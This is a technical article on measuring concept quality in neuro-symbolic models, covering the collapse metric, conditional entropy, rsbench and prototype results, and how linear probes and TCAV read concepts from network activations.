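A collapse of 0 means that the model predicts every true value at least once. If the model always makes the same prediction for a given true value, a collapse of 0 also means that it never merges two values, since t predictions can cover t values only if they all differ. A collapse of 0 does not show that any prediction is correct.

The table below compares models on 1,000 images of digits, 100 of each.

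| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every digit correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reads both 0 and 1 as 0 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| The same, but reads a single 1 correctly | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Reads every digit as the next one, and 9 as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random, using all digits equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

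The model that merges 0 and 1 has higher accuracy and F1 than the one that swaps them, but only the merger affects Cls.

In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues, who include several of the people behind rsbench, acknowledge this blind spot. They note that collapse cannot detect all reasoning shortcuts and give the example of a model that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, an error they call "completely invisible to the collapse metric".

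Their remark concerns swaps, but the table also shows a merger that Cls misses. If the model that merges 0 and 1 reads just one image in a thousand as a 1, the column for 1 is no longer empty and the score drops from 0.1 to 0. This happens even if the prediction is wrong, such as when the model mistakes a badly written 7 for a 1. Random guessing fills every column, so a model that has learned nothing also scores 0.

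### All sixteen shortcuts and solutions for XOR

For a small task, one can list every shortcut and count those that collapse misses. In an XOR task, the label is 0 if two bits are equal (00 and 11) and 1 if they differ (01 and 10). An extractor that processes both bits together can read each of the four pairs as itself or as the other pair with the same label. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings, one of which is correct.

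Within each label, the model can read the two pairs correctly, swap them or merge them, and it can merge them in two ways.

| Readings within the two labels | Number of mappings | Share of pairs read correctly | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One correct, one swapped | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One correct, one merged | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One swapped, one merged | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
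| Both merged | 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Four mappings have a collapse of 0: the correct one and three shortcuts, which swap the two bits, flip both bits, or do both. Collapse detects the other 12 shortcuts, but a lower collapse does not always mean higher accuracy. A model that misreads every pair can score 0, while one that reads three quarters of them correctly scores 0.25. Computing Cls for each bit separately would also miss the eight mappings that score 0.25, because a model that outputs three of the four pairs still outputs both values of each bit.

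The driving task gives a similar proportion. Of its 26 shortcuts, five keep all combinations of red lights and pedestrians distinct and score 0. Another 18 score 0.25, and three score 0.5.

These counts wrongly treat all shortcuts as equally likely. Marconato and colleagues report that in practice neuro-symbolic models often collapse concepts into a limited set of combinations, which makes the metric more useful than it would seem from the counts alone.

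Some methods for preventing shortcuts remove exactly the ones that collapse (Cls) can detect. Marconato and colleagues show that if the same extractor has to process each bit of the XOR task separately, it can solve the task only by reading both bit values correctly or by swapping 0 and 1. A model that read both values as 0 could never output the label 1. Swapping the values gives a collapse of 0, so in this design Cls cannot distinguish a perfect model from one that gets every bit wrong.

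Training methods can have the same effect. A reconstruction penalty requires the model to redraw its input from the concepts. This discourages mergers, because the model cannot redraw two different digits from one concept value, but it permits any one-to-one renaming. Entropy maximisation rewards the model for spreading its predictions over all concept combinations, which tends to fill empty columns whether or not the predictions are right. A fall in Cls after such training shows that the method worked as designed, but it is little evidence that the concepts now match their names.

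### How the size of the test set affects the score

One stray prediction fills a column, so a larger test set can lower the measured collapse of an unchanged model. Suppose a model has merged two digits but still outputs the lost digit at random for one image in a thousand. The merger shows up in the score only if the lost digit's column stays empty, which has a probability of 0.999ⁿ for n digit images. That probability is 43% on the standard test set of MNAdd-Half (420 pairs, or 840 images), 15% on the 960 pairs of MNAdd-EvenOdd, and below 0.01% on MNAdd-EvenOdd's 5,040 pairs from new sums.

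An evaluator could ignore columns that contain less than, say, 1% of all predictions. This would restore the score of 0.1 for the model that reads a single 1 correctly. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and it can make a rare concept value look lost even though the model recognises it.

Small test sets cause the opposite problem. If each digit appears only once and the model misreads the 3 as an 8, the column for 3 is empty and Cls is 0.1, even if the model would have recognised most other 3s. With many examples of each value, such errors almost never leave a column empty.

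For whole concept vectors, most test sets are small in this sense. The 21 yes-or-no concepts of the driving tasks have 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations, but the test sets of SDD-OIA and BDD-OIA have only 1,464 and 4,572 images. The earlier model, with 95% accuracy on each concept and independent errors, gets all 21 concepts right in 34% of images. In an extreme case, every image has a different true vector, and every wrong prediction is a vector that occurs nowhere else. For N images, the model then predicts N distinct vectors, and the true and predicted vectors together include 1.66N distinct ones. Cls is therefore 1 − 1/1.66 ≈ 0.40, even though no two images share a prediction.

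Real scenes repeat some combinations, so the effect will usually be weaker. But a moderate collapse on a task with many concepts can still reflect scattered errors instead of merged concepts. Comparing p with t helps here too. In this case both equal N, so the score doesn't prove that concepts have merged. Computing Cls on small groups of related concepts, such as the different kinds of obstacle, would also reduce the problem, because each combination would occur more often.

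### Conditional entropy as a graded alternative

Collapse registers only whether a column is empty. The conditional entropy of G given C, a standard quantity from information theory, also takes into account how much weight each column contains and how it is distributed. It measures how uncertain someone would remain about the true value after seeing only the model's prediction:

H(G | C) = −Σ P(c) Σ P(g | c) log₂ P(g | c)

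The outer sum runs over the predicted values c and the inner sum over the true values g. P(c) is the share of images for which the model predicts c, and P(g | c) is the share of those images whose true value is g. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

When the model that reads both 0 and 1 as 0 predicts 0, the true digit is equally likely to be either, which is one bit of uncertainty. The model predicts 0 for a fifth of all images, and its other predictions identify the digit with certainty, so H(G | C) is 0.2 bits. Without any model, the uncertainty about ten equally frequent digits is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Dividing H(G | C) by this figure gives the share of the information that the model has lost.

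| Model | Cls | H(G \| C) in bits | Share of information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads every digit as the next one, and 9 as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads both 0 and 1 as 0 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.06 |
| The same, but reads a single 1 correctly | 0 | 0.199 | 0.06 |
| Uses only the five odd digits, as in the rsbench example | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| Guesses at random, using all digits equally | 0 | 3.32 | 1 |
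| Always answers 0 | 0.9 | 3.32 | 1 |

The stray prediction that removed all the measured collapse changes the conditional entropy by only 0.001 bits. Random guessing and a constant answer get the same score because neither provides any information about the digit. Conditional entropy also doesn't indicate collapse just because some names are unused. For example, a model that reads every 0 as a 2 and every 1 as a 3 has an entropy of 0. For the XOR mappings, with all four pairs equally frequent, the share of information lost happens to equal Cls in every case.

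H(G | C) still does not detect swapped concepts. It is 0 whenever no two true values share a prediction, which is exactly the condition for distinct concepts, and it does not depend on the concepts' names. Entropy can therefore replace collapse but not accuracy.

Entropy also fails to distinguish mergers from ordinary mistakes. A model that reads 90% of each digit's images correctly and scatters its errors evenly over the other nine digits has an entropy of 0.79 bits. This is about four times the entropy of the model that merges 0 and 1, although both are 90% accurate. The entropy is higher because scattered errors leave some doubt about every predicted digit, whereas the merger affects only one. Yet the first model has a usable concept for every digit, while the second can no longer tell 0 from 1. Cls separates the models correctly, with scores of 0 and 0.1. The confusion matrix also separates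 them and shows which digits were merged.

Conditional entropy gives little weight to rare values. If two values each occur in 1% of images, merging them changes it by only 0.02 bits, even if one is a pedestrian and the other a red light. Weighting all true values equally instead of by frequency corrects for this.

With many concepts and few images, entropy understates collapse. In the extreme case with 21 concepts, the model predicts a different vector for every image, so each column of the matrix contains a single image and H(G | C) is 0. It would be 0 even if the vectors were random. An entropy of 0 would mean the concepts are perfectly distinct, but Cls is about 0.40 for the same predictions, which would mean serious collapse. Neither score is reliable until most vectors occur several times in the test set.

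A different entropy can help when annotations are missing. Marconato and colleagues describe training several models to high label accuracy, averaging their concept predictions for each image and computing the entropy of the average, which rises when the predictions differ. If one model classifies red lights and pedestrians correctly and another swaps them, both with full confidence, the average for an image containing only a red light is split evenly between the two concepts. Its entropy is one bit, although H(G | C) is 0 for each model. If both models instead classify pedestrians as red lights, the entropy of the average is 0 because their predictions match, even though each model has merged the two concepts.

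## What the three scores show when read together

A concept F1 of 0.3 can come from merged concepts, swapped concepts or guesswork. Label F1 and collapse (Cls) help narrow down the cause. Label F1 shows whether the model has learned the task at all, and Cls shows whether some concept values have disappeared from its predictions. The table gives a measured case for each common combination of scores.

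| Label F1 | Concept F1 | Cls | Most likely explanation | Measured case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | Merged concepts | DeepProbLog on MNAdd-EvenOdd | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.01 | Swapped concepts | DeepProbLog on an XOR of four bits | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Merged concepts, hidden by stray predictions | DeepProbLog on digit equations | Bortolotti and colleagues |
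| 0.15 (accuracy 0.83) | 0.89 | 0.00 | Mostly correct concepts with scattered errors | Abductive learning on MNAdd-EvenOdd | *Right for the Right Reasons* |
| 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 | Partly correct concepts, inadequate inference layer | Concept bottleneck model on Kand-Logic | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.64 | Task not learned | Logic Tensor Networks on Kand-Logic | *Right for the Right Reasons* |
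| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Correct concepts | DeepProbLog with prototypes on MNAdd-EvenOdd | *Right for the Right Reasons* |

These explanations are inferences from averages over several training runs. Confirming them would require the confusion matrix of each run.

### The 2024 rsbench experiment

Bortolotti and colleagues used the three scores to compare five architectures: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary network, and a small network on top of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. They trained each with ten random seeds for up to 40 passes through the data and kept the version with the best F1 on a validation set. Only the bottleneck model received concept annotations, with 100 examples of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9 for MNAdd-EvenOdd and 20 examples of red figures, squares and circles for Kand-Logic. For CLIP and the ordinary network,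 they used probes to extract the concepts from the activations.

| Model | Digits: label F1 | Digits: concept F1 | Digits: Cls | Kand-Logic: label F1 | Kand-Logic: concept F1 | Kand-Logic: Cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
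| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

DeepProbLog predicted the sums well, although it used about four of the ten digit values on average. Its concept F1 of 0.06 is below the 0.10 expected from random guessing, which suggests that it misclassified the digits systematically.

The bottleneck model had the best concept F1 on the digits, at 0.44, but a model that classified only the four annotated digits correctly could reach 0.40. This suggests that the annotations did little for the other six digits. The ordinary network's average is hard to interpret because its label F1 had a standard deviation of 0.38 across runs. Some runs evidently learned the task and others failed.

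On Kand-Logic, the bottleneck model scored best on concepts and worst on labels. Its label F1 of 0.36 is close to the 0.33 that a model would get by always giving the same answer to a balanced yes-or-no question. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the model's linear inference layer, which cannot express the logical pattern, so low label scores do not necessarily mean bad concepts.

CLIP predicted the labels almost perfectly and showed no collapse, but its concept F1 was 0.32. Each figure in Kand-Logic has one of three shapes and one of three colours. If concept F1 is an average over shape and colour, random guessing would give about 0.33, and so would swapping two of the three values and getting the other right. Both would give a collapse score (Cls) of 0, but conditional entropy would distinguish them. The network might instead represent the figures well while the probes fail to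 read them. The researchers attribute part of the low collapse in CLIP and the ordinary network to noise from the probes.

### Swaps and hidden mergers

A smaller test from the same paper shows swapping more clearly. The model receives four handwritten bits and must output their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Each bit has its own extractor. Inverting the output of an even number of extractors leaves the XOR unchanged, so eight solutions fit the labels: one with no inverted extractors, six with two and one with all four.

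Over five runs, DeepProbLog had a label accuracy of 99% and a concept accuracy of 51%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Even one run with no inverted extractors (100% concept accuracy) or with four (0%) would have produced a much larger spread, so most likely every run read two bits correctly and inverted the other two. Guessing would also have given a concept accuracy of about 50%, but label accuracy would then have been about 50% too. Separate accuracies for the four bits would show this pattern.

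Another test shows how stray predictions can hide a merger. The model receives eight digits and must determine whether the first two have the same sum as the next two, and whether the fifth and sixth have the same product as the last two.

| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary network | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

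DeepProbLog's concept F1 of 0.03 suggests that it classified most images as one or a few digits and predicted the others just often enough to fill their columns. Guesses spread evenly over the ten digits would give an F1 of about 0.10, and always predicting the same digit would give 0.02. Filling the columns takes very few predictions in a test set of 2,400 digit images, but it is enough to make the concepts look almost perfectly distinct by Cls alone.

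### Comparing label accuracy with concept accuracy

For digit sums, you can quickly tell reasoning shortcuts from ordinary mistakes by comparing label accuracy with the square of concept accuracy. If a model misreads digits independently, that square is the probability that it gets both digits right. Most single misreadings make the sum wrong, so label accuracy should be close to the square. Under a reasoning shortcut, label accuracy is much higher because the errors cancel out.

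The published results on MNAdd-EvenOdd fit this pattern. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports a concept accuracy of 0.08 for DeepProbLog without any annotations. Its square is less than 0.01, but label accuracy was 0.87, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. The paper also tested abductive learning, a method that uses the rules to infer which concepts could explain a label. After pretraining on a few annotated digits and altered copies of them, its concept accuracy was 0.90. The square of that is 0.81, close to the label accuracy of 0.83, as expected from scattered errors.

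Label F1 would have been misleading here, since it was only 0.15 for the pretrained model. The paper's list of training pairs contains only three sums (6, 10 and 12). If the test set has the same three and scattered errors lead the model to predict 15 other sums at least once, macro F1 averages three good scores with 15 zeros and cannot exceed 0.17. This probably also explains why semantic loss, a method that penalises concepts for violating the rules, had a label accuracy of 0.97 but a label F1 of only 0.74 when combined with the paper's own technique. Predicting just one extra sum would limit label F1 to 0.75. The paper instead attributes the 0.74 to a training objective that tolerates occasional errors.

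### One labelled image per concept

*Right for the Right Reasons* gives each concept value a prototype. The extractor converts every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the prototype for "3" is the average embedding of the labelled 3s. The model classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. Training on the sums still adjusts the extractor, but each update also depends on how closely an image resembles the labelled examples.

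With one labelled image for each of the ten digits, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.96 and its collapse fell from 0.67 to 0.00. Pretraining an ordinary extractor on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave a concept F1 of 0.55 and a collapse of 0.32. The improvement therefore came mostly from how the model used the labels.

On Kand-Logic, concept F1 was almost as high with pretraining (0.91) as with prototypes (0.94). Both had a collapse of 0.00, but label F1 was 0.80 with pretraining and 0.99 with prototypes. The label depends on nine figures, so small differences in the concepts can affect label F1. With prototypes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept value had no labelled image.

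The results on real driving images were much weaker. The researchers annotated 126 images from BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts.

| DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Cls | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Pretraining on the annotated images | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Prototypes | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Prototypes cut collapse by more than half, but concept F1 reached only 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The model used many more combinations of concepts, most of them apparently wrong, and its label F1 fell. Pretraining gave the highest concept accuracy and the lowest concept F1, as one would expect from a model that predicts rare concepts are absent.

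Two features of the data make high scores difficult to achieve. Three of the 21 concepts occur in fewer than 1% of the training images, so a random sample of 126 contains about one example of each. The annotations also record reasons for an action instead of everything in view. One image shows pedestrians crossing at a red light, but the annotation leaves them out because the car stopped for the light. A detector that correctly found these pedestrians would lose points.

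### Entropy, reconstruction and partial supervision

*Right for the Right Reasons* also compared prototypes with three older remedies on MNAdd-EvenOdd: entropy maximisation, reconstruction and partial supervision (with labels for every 4 and 9 in the training data). Each cell gives concept F1 followed by collapse.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
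| None | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.68 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.01 / 0.70 |
| Entropy | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.70 |
| Partial supervision | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.12 / 0.71 | 0.22 / 0.60 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.09 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.70 |
| Reconstruction and partial supervision | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Entropy and partial supervision | 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.50 |
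| All three | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 |

The training sums explain why a collapse of 0.70 appears so often. The pairs of even digits are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A model that reads 0 and 6 as 3, 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7 gets all four sums right, and the odd digits can use the same three values. The model then uses only three values for the ten digits, which is a collapse of 0.70, and reads every digit wrong. A model that reads each digit separately and gets every training sum right cannot have a collapse above 0.70, because those sums are only possible if it reads 0, 2 and 4 as three different values.

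Entropy maximisation reduced the collapse of Logic Tensor Networks to 0.08, but concept F1 reached only 0.55, so the model used nearly all the digits but still misread many images. Adding reconstruction raised concept F1 slightly but more than doubled collapse, so which version is better depends on the score used.

Partial supervision should in theory be enough to determine every digit. If the model reads 4 correctly, the training sums determine how it must read 6 and 8, and these determine 0 and 2. Reading 9 correctly does the same for the other odd digits. Yet DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.01 with partial supervision alone, so it misread even the two annotated digits. Its label accuracy was only 0.75, which means the problem was unsuccessful training rather than a shortcut that fitted all the labels.

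The paper concludes that the older remedies match prototypes only when all three are combined, but in its own results DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did not need reconstruction. With only entropy and partial supervision, they reached concept F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.98. The main advantage of prototypes on these two systems is that they require only ten labelled digits. Partial supervision requires about 3,400 if all pairs are equally common, because half of the possible training pairs contain a 4 or a 9.

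### Why two papers disagree about Logic Tensor Networks

On Kand-Logic, Bortolotti and colleagues found no collapse in Logic Tensor Networks, whereas *Right for the Right Reasons* reports a collapse of 0.64 for the same system without prototypes. The papers use the same task and similar fuzzy-logic settings but differ in several other ways.

| | rsbench | Prototype study, one extractor | Prototype study, two extractors |
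|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | One for shape and colour | One for shape and colour | Separate for shape and colour |
| Passes through the data | Up to 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Label F1 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Concept F1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Cls | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

A different definition of collapse is unlikely to be the cause. The maximum Cls for a concept with three values is 0.67, and both papers report higher values for other systems on this task. Both must therefore have computed Cls over the nine combinations of shape and colour.

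The number of extractors explains part of the gap. In the prototype study, using separate extractors for shape and colour raised collapse from 0.26 to 0.64. The colour extractor can then end up predicting only one colour while the shape extractor still predicts all three shapes. In that case the model predicts three of the nine combinations, which gives a Cls of 0.67. These collapse scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.22 for one extractor and 0.16 for two.

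The difference in label F1 matters more. In the prototype study, both versions had a label accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, so they had not learned the task. Their collapse is not evidence of a reasoning shortcut, because a model that uses a shortcut still predicts the labels correctly. Shorter training may explain the low accuracy, though neither paper tests this.

Entropy maximisation may also have contributed. The settings in *rsbench* include an entropy term for Logic Tensor Networks on Kand-Logic, although the paper's method description mentions it only for digits. This term would push collapse towards 0. The prototype study lists the same weight, but it is unclear whether the version without prototypes used it.

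Collapse scores from different papers are comparable only if the models solve the task about equally well and have similar extractors. Developers of a new method need to train their own baseline under the same conditions, and that baseline should have learned the labels. Otherwise, an apparent reduction in collapse may come from better training rather than from the method.

### Results from 2026

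*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a simpler training method called Soft-PNet. For each training example, the method keeps a list of concept combinations that fit the label and gives more weight to those that match the prototypes. It then trains the extractor towards the weighted list, so researchers no longer have to design a separate loss function for every task.

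They compared it with semantic loss plus prototypes and with soft grounding, an older method that searches the same kind of combinations without labelled images. The tasks included Visual Sudoku, in which a model decides whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits is valid. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Method | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
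| MNAdd-EvenOdd, new sums | Soft grounding | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| | Semantic loss with prototypes | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| | Soft-PNet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Visual Sudoku | Soft grounding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| | Semantic loss with prototypes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| | Soft-PNet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic loss with prototypes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| | Soft-PNet | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

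The paper does not report collapse, but soft grounding's concept accuracy and macro F1 on Sudoku were almost identical, which suggests that it swapped digits rather than merging them. Renaming the four digits consistently never changes whether a board is valid, so 24 one-to-one readings of the digits fit the labels equally well. Under any of these readings, the two scores are equal if the digits are equally common, whereas merging digits usually lowers F1 more than accuracy.

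In the original prototype study, semantic loss with prototypes had a concept F1 of 0.98 on the dig ​it task, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but Galván-López and colleagues obtained 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.20. They attribute the spread to runs that learned shortcuts. Testing on new sums should make little difference to concept F1, because the extractor processes each digit separately. One labelled image per digit may therefore prevent shortcuts less reliably than the first results suggested.

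On Kand-Logic, the two papers report similar concept accuracy (0.91 and 0.92) but different concept F1 (0.82 and 0.92), so they probably computed F1 differently. Scoring the nine combinations of shape and colour instead of each property separately would explain the lower figure, because a model that gets each property right 91% of the time gets both right about 83% of the time if its errors are independent.

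Song and Hoehndorf used no labelled concepts. Their method gives less weight to concept combinations that break additional expert rules, but doesn't exclude them. On ordinary digit addition, it reached a concept F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 for the alternatives and 0.99 for a model with full concept annotations. All but one of these models had about 99% label accuracy. The gain depended on a rule about the order of the two digits, which they had built into the data. Without that rule, concept F1 fell to 0.26.

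On the paper's six-concept version of BDD-OIA, the method had a concept F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.28 to 0.33 for the alternatives. Full concept annotations raised it only to 0.46, so the image features, the annotations or both must limit the score on real driving images, in addition to shortcuts. Label accuracy was about 77% in every case, so it was almost no help in identifying which model had better concepts.

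In these results, one labelled image per concept value is usually enough to reach concept F1 scores above 0.9 on handwritten digits and between about 0.8 and 0.94 on Kand-Logic. Methods without labelled concepts score much lower on digits, and no method comes close to these scores on real driving images.

Where wrong concepts remain likely, a model can report several possible values instead of one. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use annotated examples to build sets that contain the true concepts with a chosen probability, then remove values that are inconsistent with the rules and the plausible labels. If a model confidently misreads most 3s as 5s, a set that reliably includes the true digit must include values that the model gives almost no probability. Such sets become large, so users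 can see that the model may be wrong even when it is confident.

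## Reading concepts from hidden layers with probes

To score an ordinary network's concepts, evaluators must first read them from its activations, usually with a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations in one hidden layer and predicts that a concept is present if the sum exceeds a threshold.

### Training a linear probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and run the network, without changing its weights, on inputs with concept annotations.
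2. Reduce each input's activations at that layer to one list of numbers, h.
3. Fit weights w and a bias b so that w · h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of training.
5. Repeat with a new probe for every layer and every concept.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used this method to look for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in language models. For ambition, they had a language model write 11,854 short texts in pairs. Both texts in a pair follow the structure of the same passage from a book, but only one expresses ambition, so a probe should not be able to identify ambition from sentence structure. They trained the probes on 70% of the texts, used 10% to tune the training, and tested the probes on the other 20%.

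The results depend on how researchers get a single list of activations in the second step. A language model has a separate list for every token (a word or part of a word), and an image model has one for every patch of the image. Researchers usually take the last token's list or average all the lists. Averaging over an image discards most of the information about where things are.

Probes must be tested on new inputs because linear probes can easily memorise their training data. In the driving study by Theodoridis and colleagues, a probe for a yes-or-no concept had 800 training images and, in some cases, 4,096 or more activation values per image. With more values than images, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. For most concepts, the test images came from a simulated town that did not appear in training, so the probe could not benefit from recognising a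 familiar background.

### Presence and influence

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a concept activation vector, v. A method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how one of the network's outputs, f, responds to a small step in that direction:

S = ∇f(h) · v

The gradient ∇f(h) measures how sensitive the output is to each activation value. If S is positive, moving the activations towards the concept raises the output. The TCAV score for a class is the share of that class's inputs for which S is positive.

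A probe measures whether a concept is present in the activations, whereas TCAV measures the concept's influence on a prediction. Suppose a layer has one activation value for red lights and another for billboards, and the output for "stop" is twice the red-light value. A probe can detect billboards perfectly, but TCAV's sensitivity S for billboards is 0 because the billboard value does not affect the output. For red lights, S is 2 on every image, including those without a red light, because increasing the red-light value would raise the output for "stop" in those images too.

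The distinction also matters in language models. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) sharply lowered a model's score on a toxicity probe without changing the next word it produced.

### How TCAV changes concept collapse

For the ordinary network and CLIP, Bortolotti and colleagues used the sign of S, rather than the probe's output, to decide whether a concept was present. They write in the main text that noise from TCAV lowers collapse and in the appendix that TCAV can lead to overestimating it, and both can happen.

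TCAV can overestimate collapse because S depends on the output as well as the input. Suppose a driving network represents red lights and pedestrians separately, and a final linear layer combines them into outputs for "stop" and "go". Each output then has the same gradient for every image. Both concepts raise "stop" and lower "go", so each concept's reading depends only on which label the network predicts. In the table, the first entry in each pair is for "red light" and the second is for "pedestrian".

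| True concepts | Probe's answer | Predicted label | Reading from the sign of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Go | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Stop | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Stop | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Stop | (1, 1) |

The probe's outputs have a collapse (Cls) of 0. The TCAV readings contain only two of the four combinations, so their Cls is 0.5 even though the network has not merged any concepts.

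The appendix gives a different reason: a linear classifier may fail to capture a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way. A probe that cannot find a concept may always predict the more common answer, which also leaves columns of the confusion matrix empty.

Noise has the opposite effect. When more nonlinear layers follow the probed one, the gradient changes from image to image. If a concept has little influence on the output, S is close to 0 and its sign can depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a network has merged pedestrians with red lights, so an exact reading would give only (0, 0) and (1, 0), and Cls would be 0.5. If noise flips each entry in 2% of cases, a test set of 1,000 images split equally among the four true combinations will produce about five readings of (0, 1) and 15 of (1, 1). All four columns then have entries, so Cls is 0.

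The results on SDD-OIA, the synthetic driving task, illustrate the problem.

| Model | How its concepts were read | Concept F1 | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Direct output | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Direct output | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary network | TCAV | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| CLIP | TCAV | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The ordinary network and CLIP appear to have far more distinct concepts, but their concept F1 is slightly lower. They may actually have more distinct concepts, or TCAV may have spread its readings across many combinations of the 21 concepts. Reporting the probes' outputs alongside the TCAV readings would help distinguish these explanations, as would applying TCAV to a hidden layer of the neuro-symbolic models.

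### Testing each probe on the other concepts

A probe can be accurate on its own concept and still respond to others. For example, a probe for red lights could partly respond to pedestrians. To check for this, researchers can test every probe on every concept and arrange the accuracies in a matrix, with a row for each probe and a column for each concept. If each probe responds only to its own concept, accuracy is high on the diagonal and at chance level elsewhere.

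The chance level, calculated as for Cohen's kappa, differs between cells. It is 50% if the probe answers "present" for half of the inputs or if the concept occurs in half of them. It is 58% if the probe answers "present" for a third of the inputs and the concept occurs in a quarter of them.

The concepts also need to occur independently of each other in the test set. If two concepts each occur in half of the images, and are both present or both absent in 80% of them, a perfect probe for one will have 80% accuracy on the other. That overlap comes from the images, so it isn't evidence that the network mixes up the two concepts.

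Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran this test on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). These four concepts have 11 values in total, and the researchers trained a probe for each value on the models' middle layers. The probes were almost perfect on their own values and at chance level on the values of other concepts. On other values of the same concept they scored below chance, as they should. For example, if positive, negative and neutral sentences are equally common, a perfect probe for "positive" matches the "negative" label only on the neutral sentences, a third of the total.

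### Beards and neckties

Correlated concepts can have similar directions even when a network represents them separately. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, give the example of "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where both often appear on men. Their baseline method computes each concept's direction from the average difference between activations with and without the concept.

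To see how the overlap arises, suppose a network has one activation value for beards and another for neckties, each either 0 or 1. Half of the training images contain a beard, half contain a necktie, and the two values match in 80% of images. The average activations are (1, 0.8) with a beard and (0, 0.2) without one, and the beard direction is their difference, (1, 0.6). Likewise, the necktie direction is (0.6, 1). The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88, although the network keeps the two concepts completely separate.

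The matrix of accuracies can miss this overlap. The table shows the results of applying the beard direction to all four combinations. The threshold is 0.8, halfway between the average scores with and without a beard.

| Beard | Necktie | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | No beard |
| No | Yes | 0.6 | No beard |
| Yes | No | 1 | Beard |
| Yes | Yes | 1.6 | Beard |

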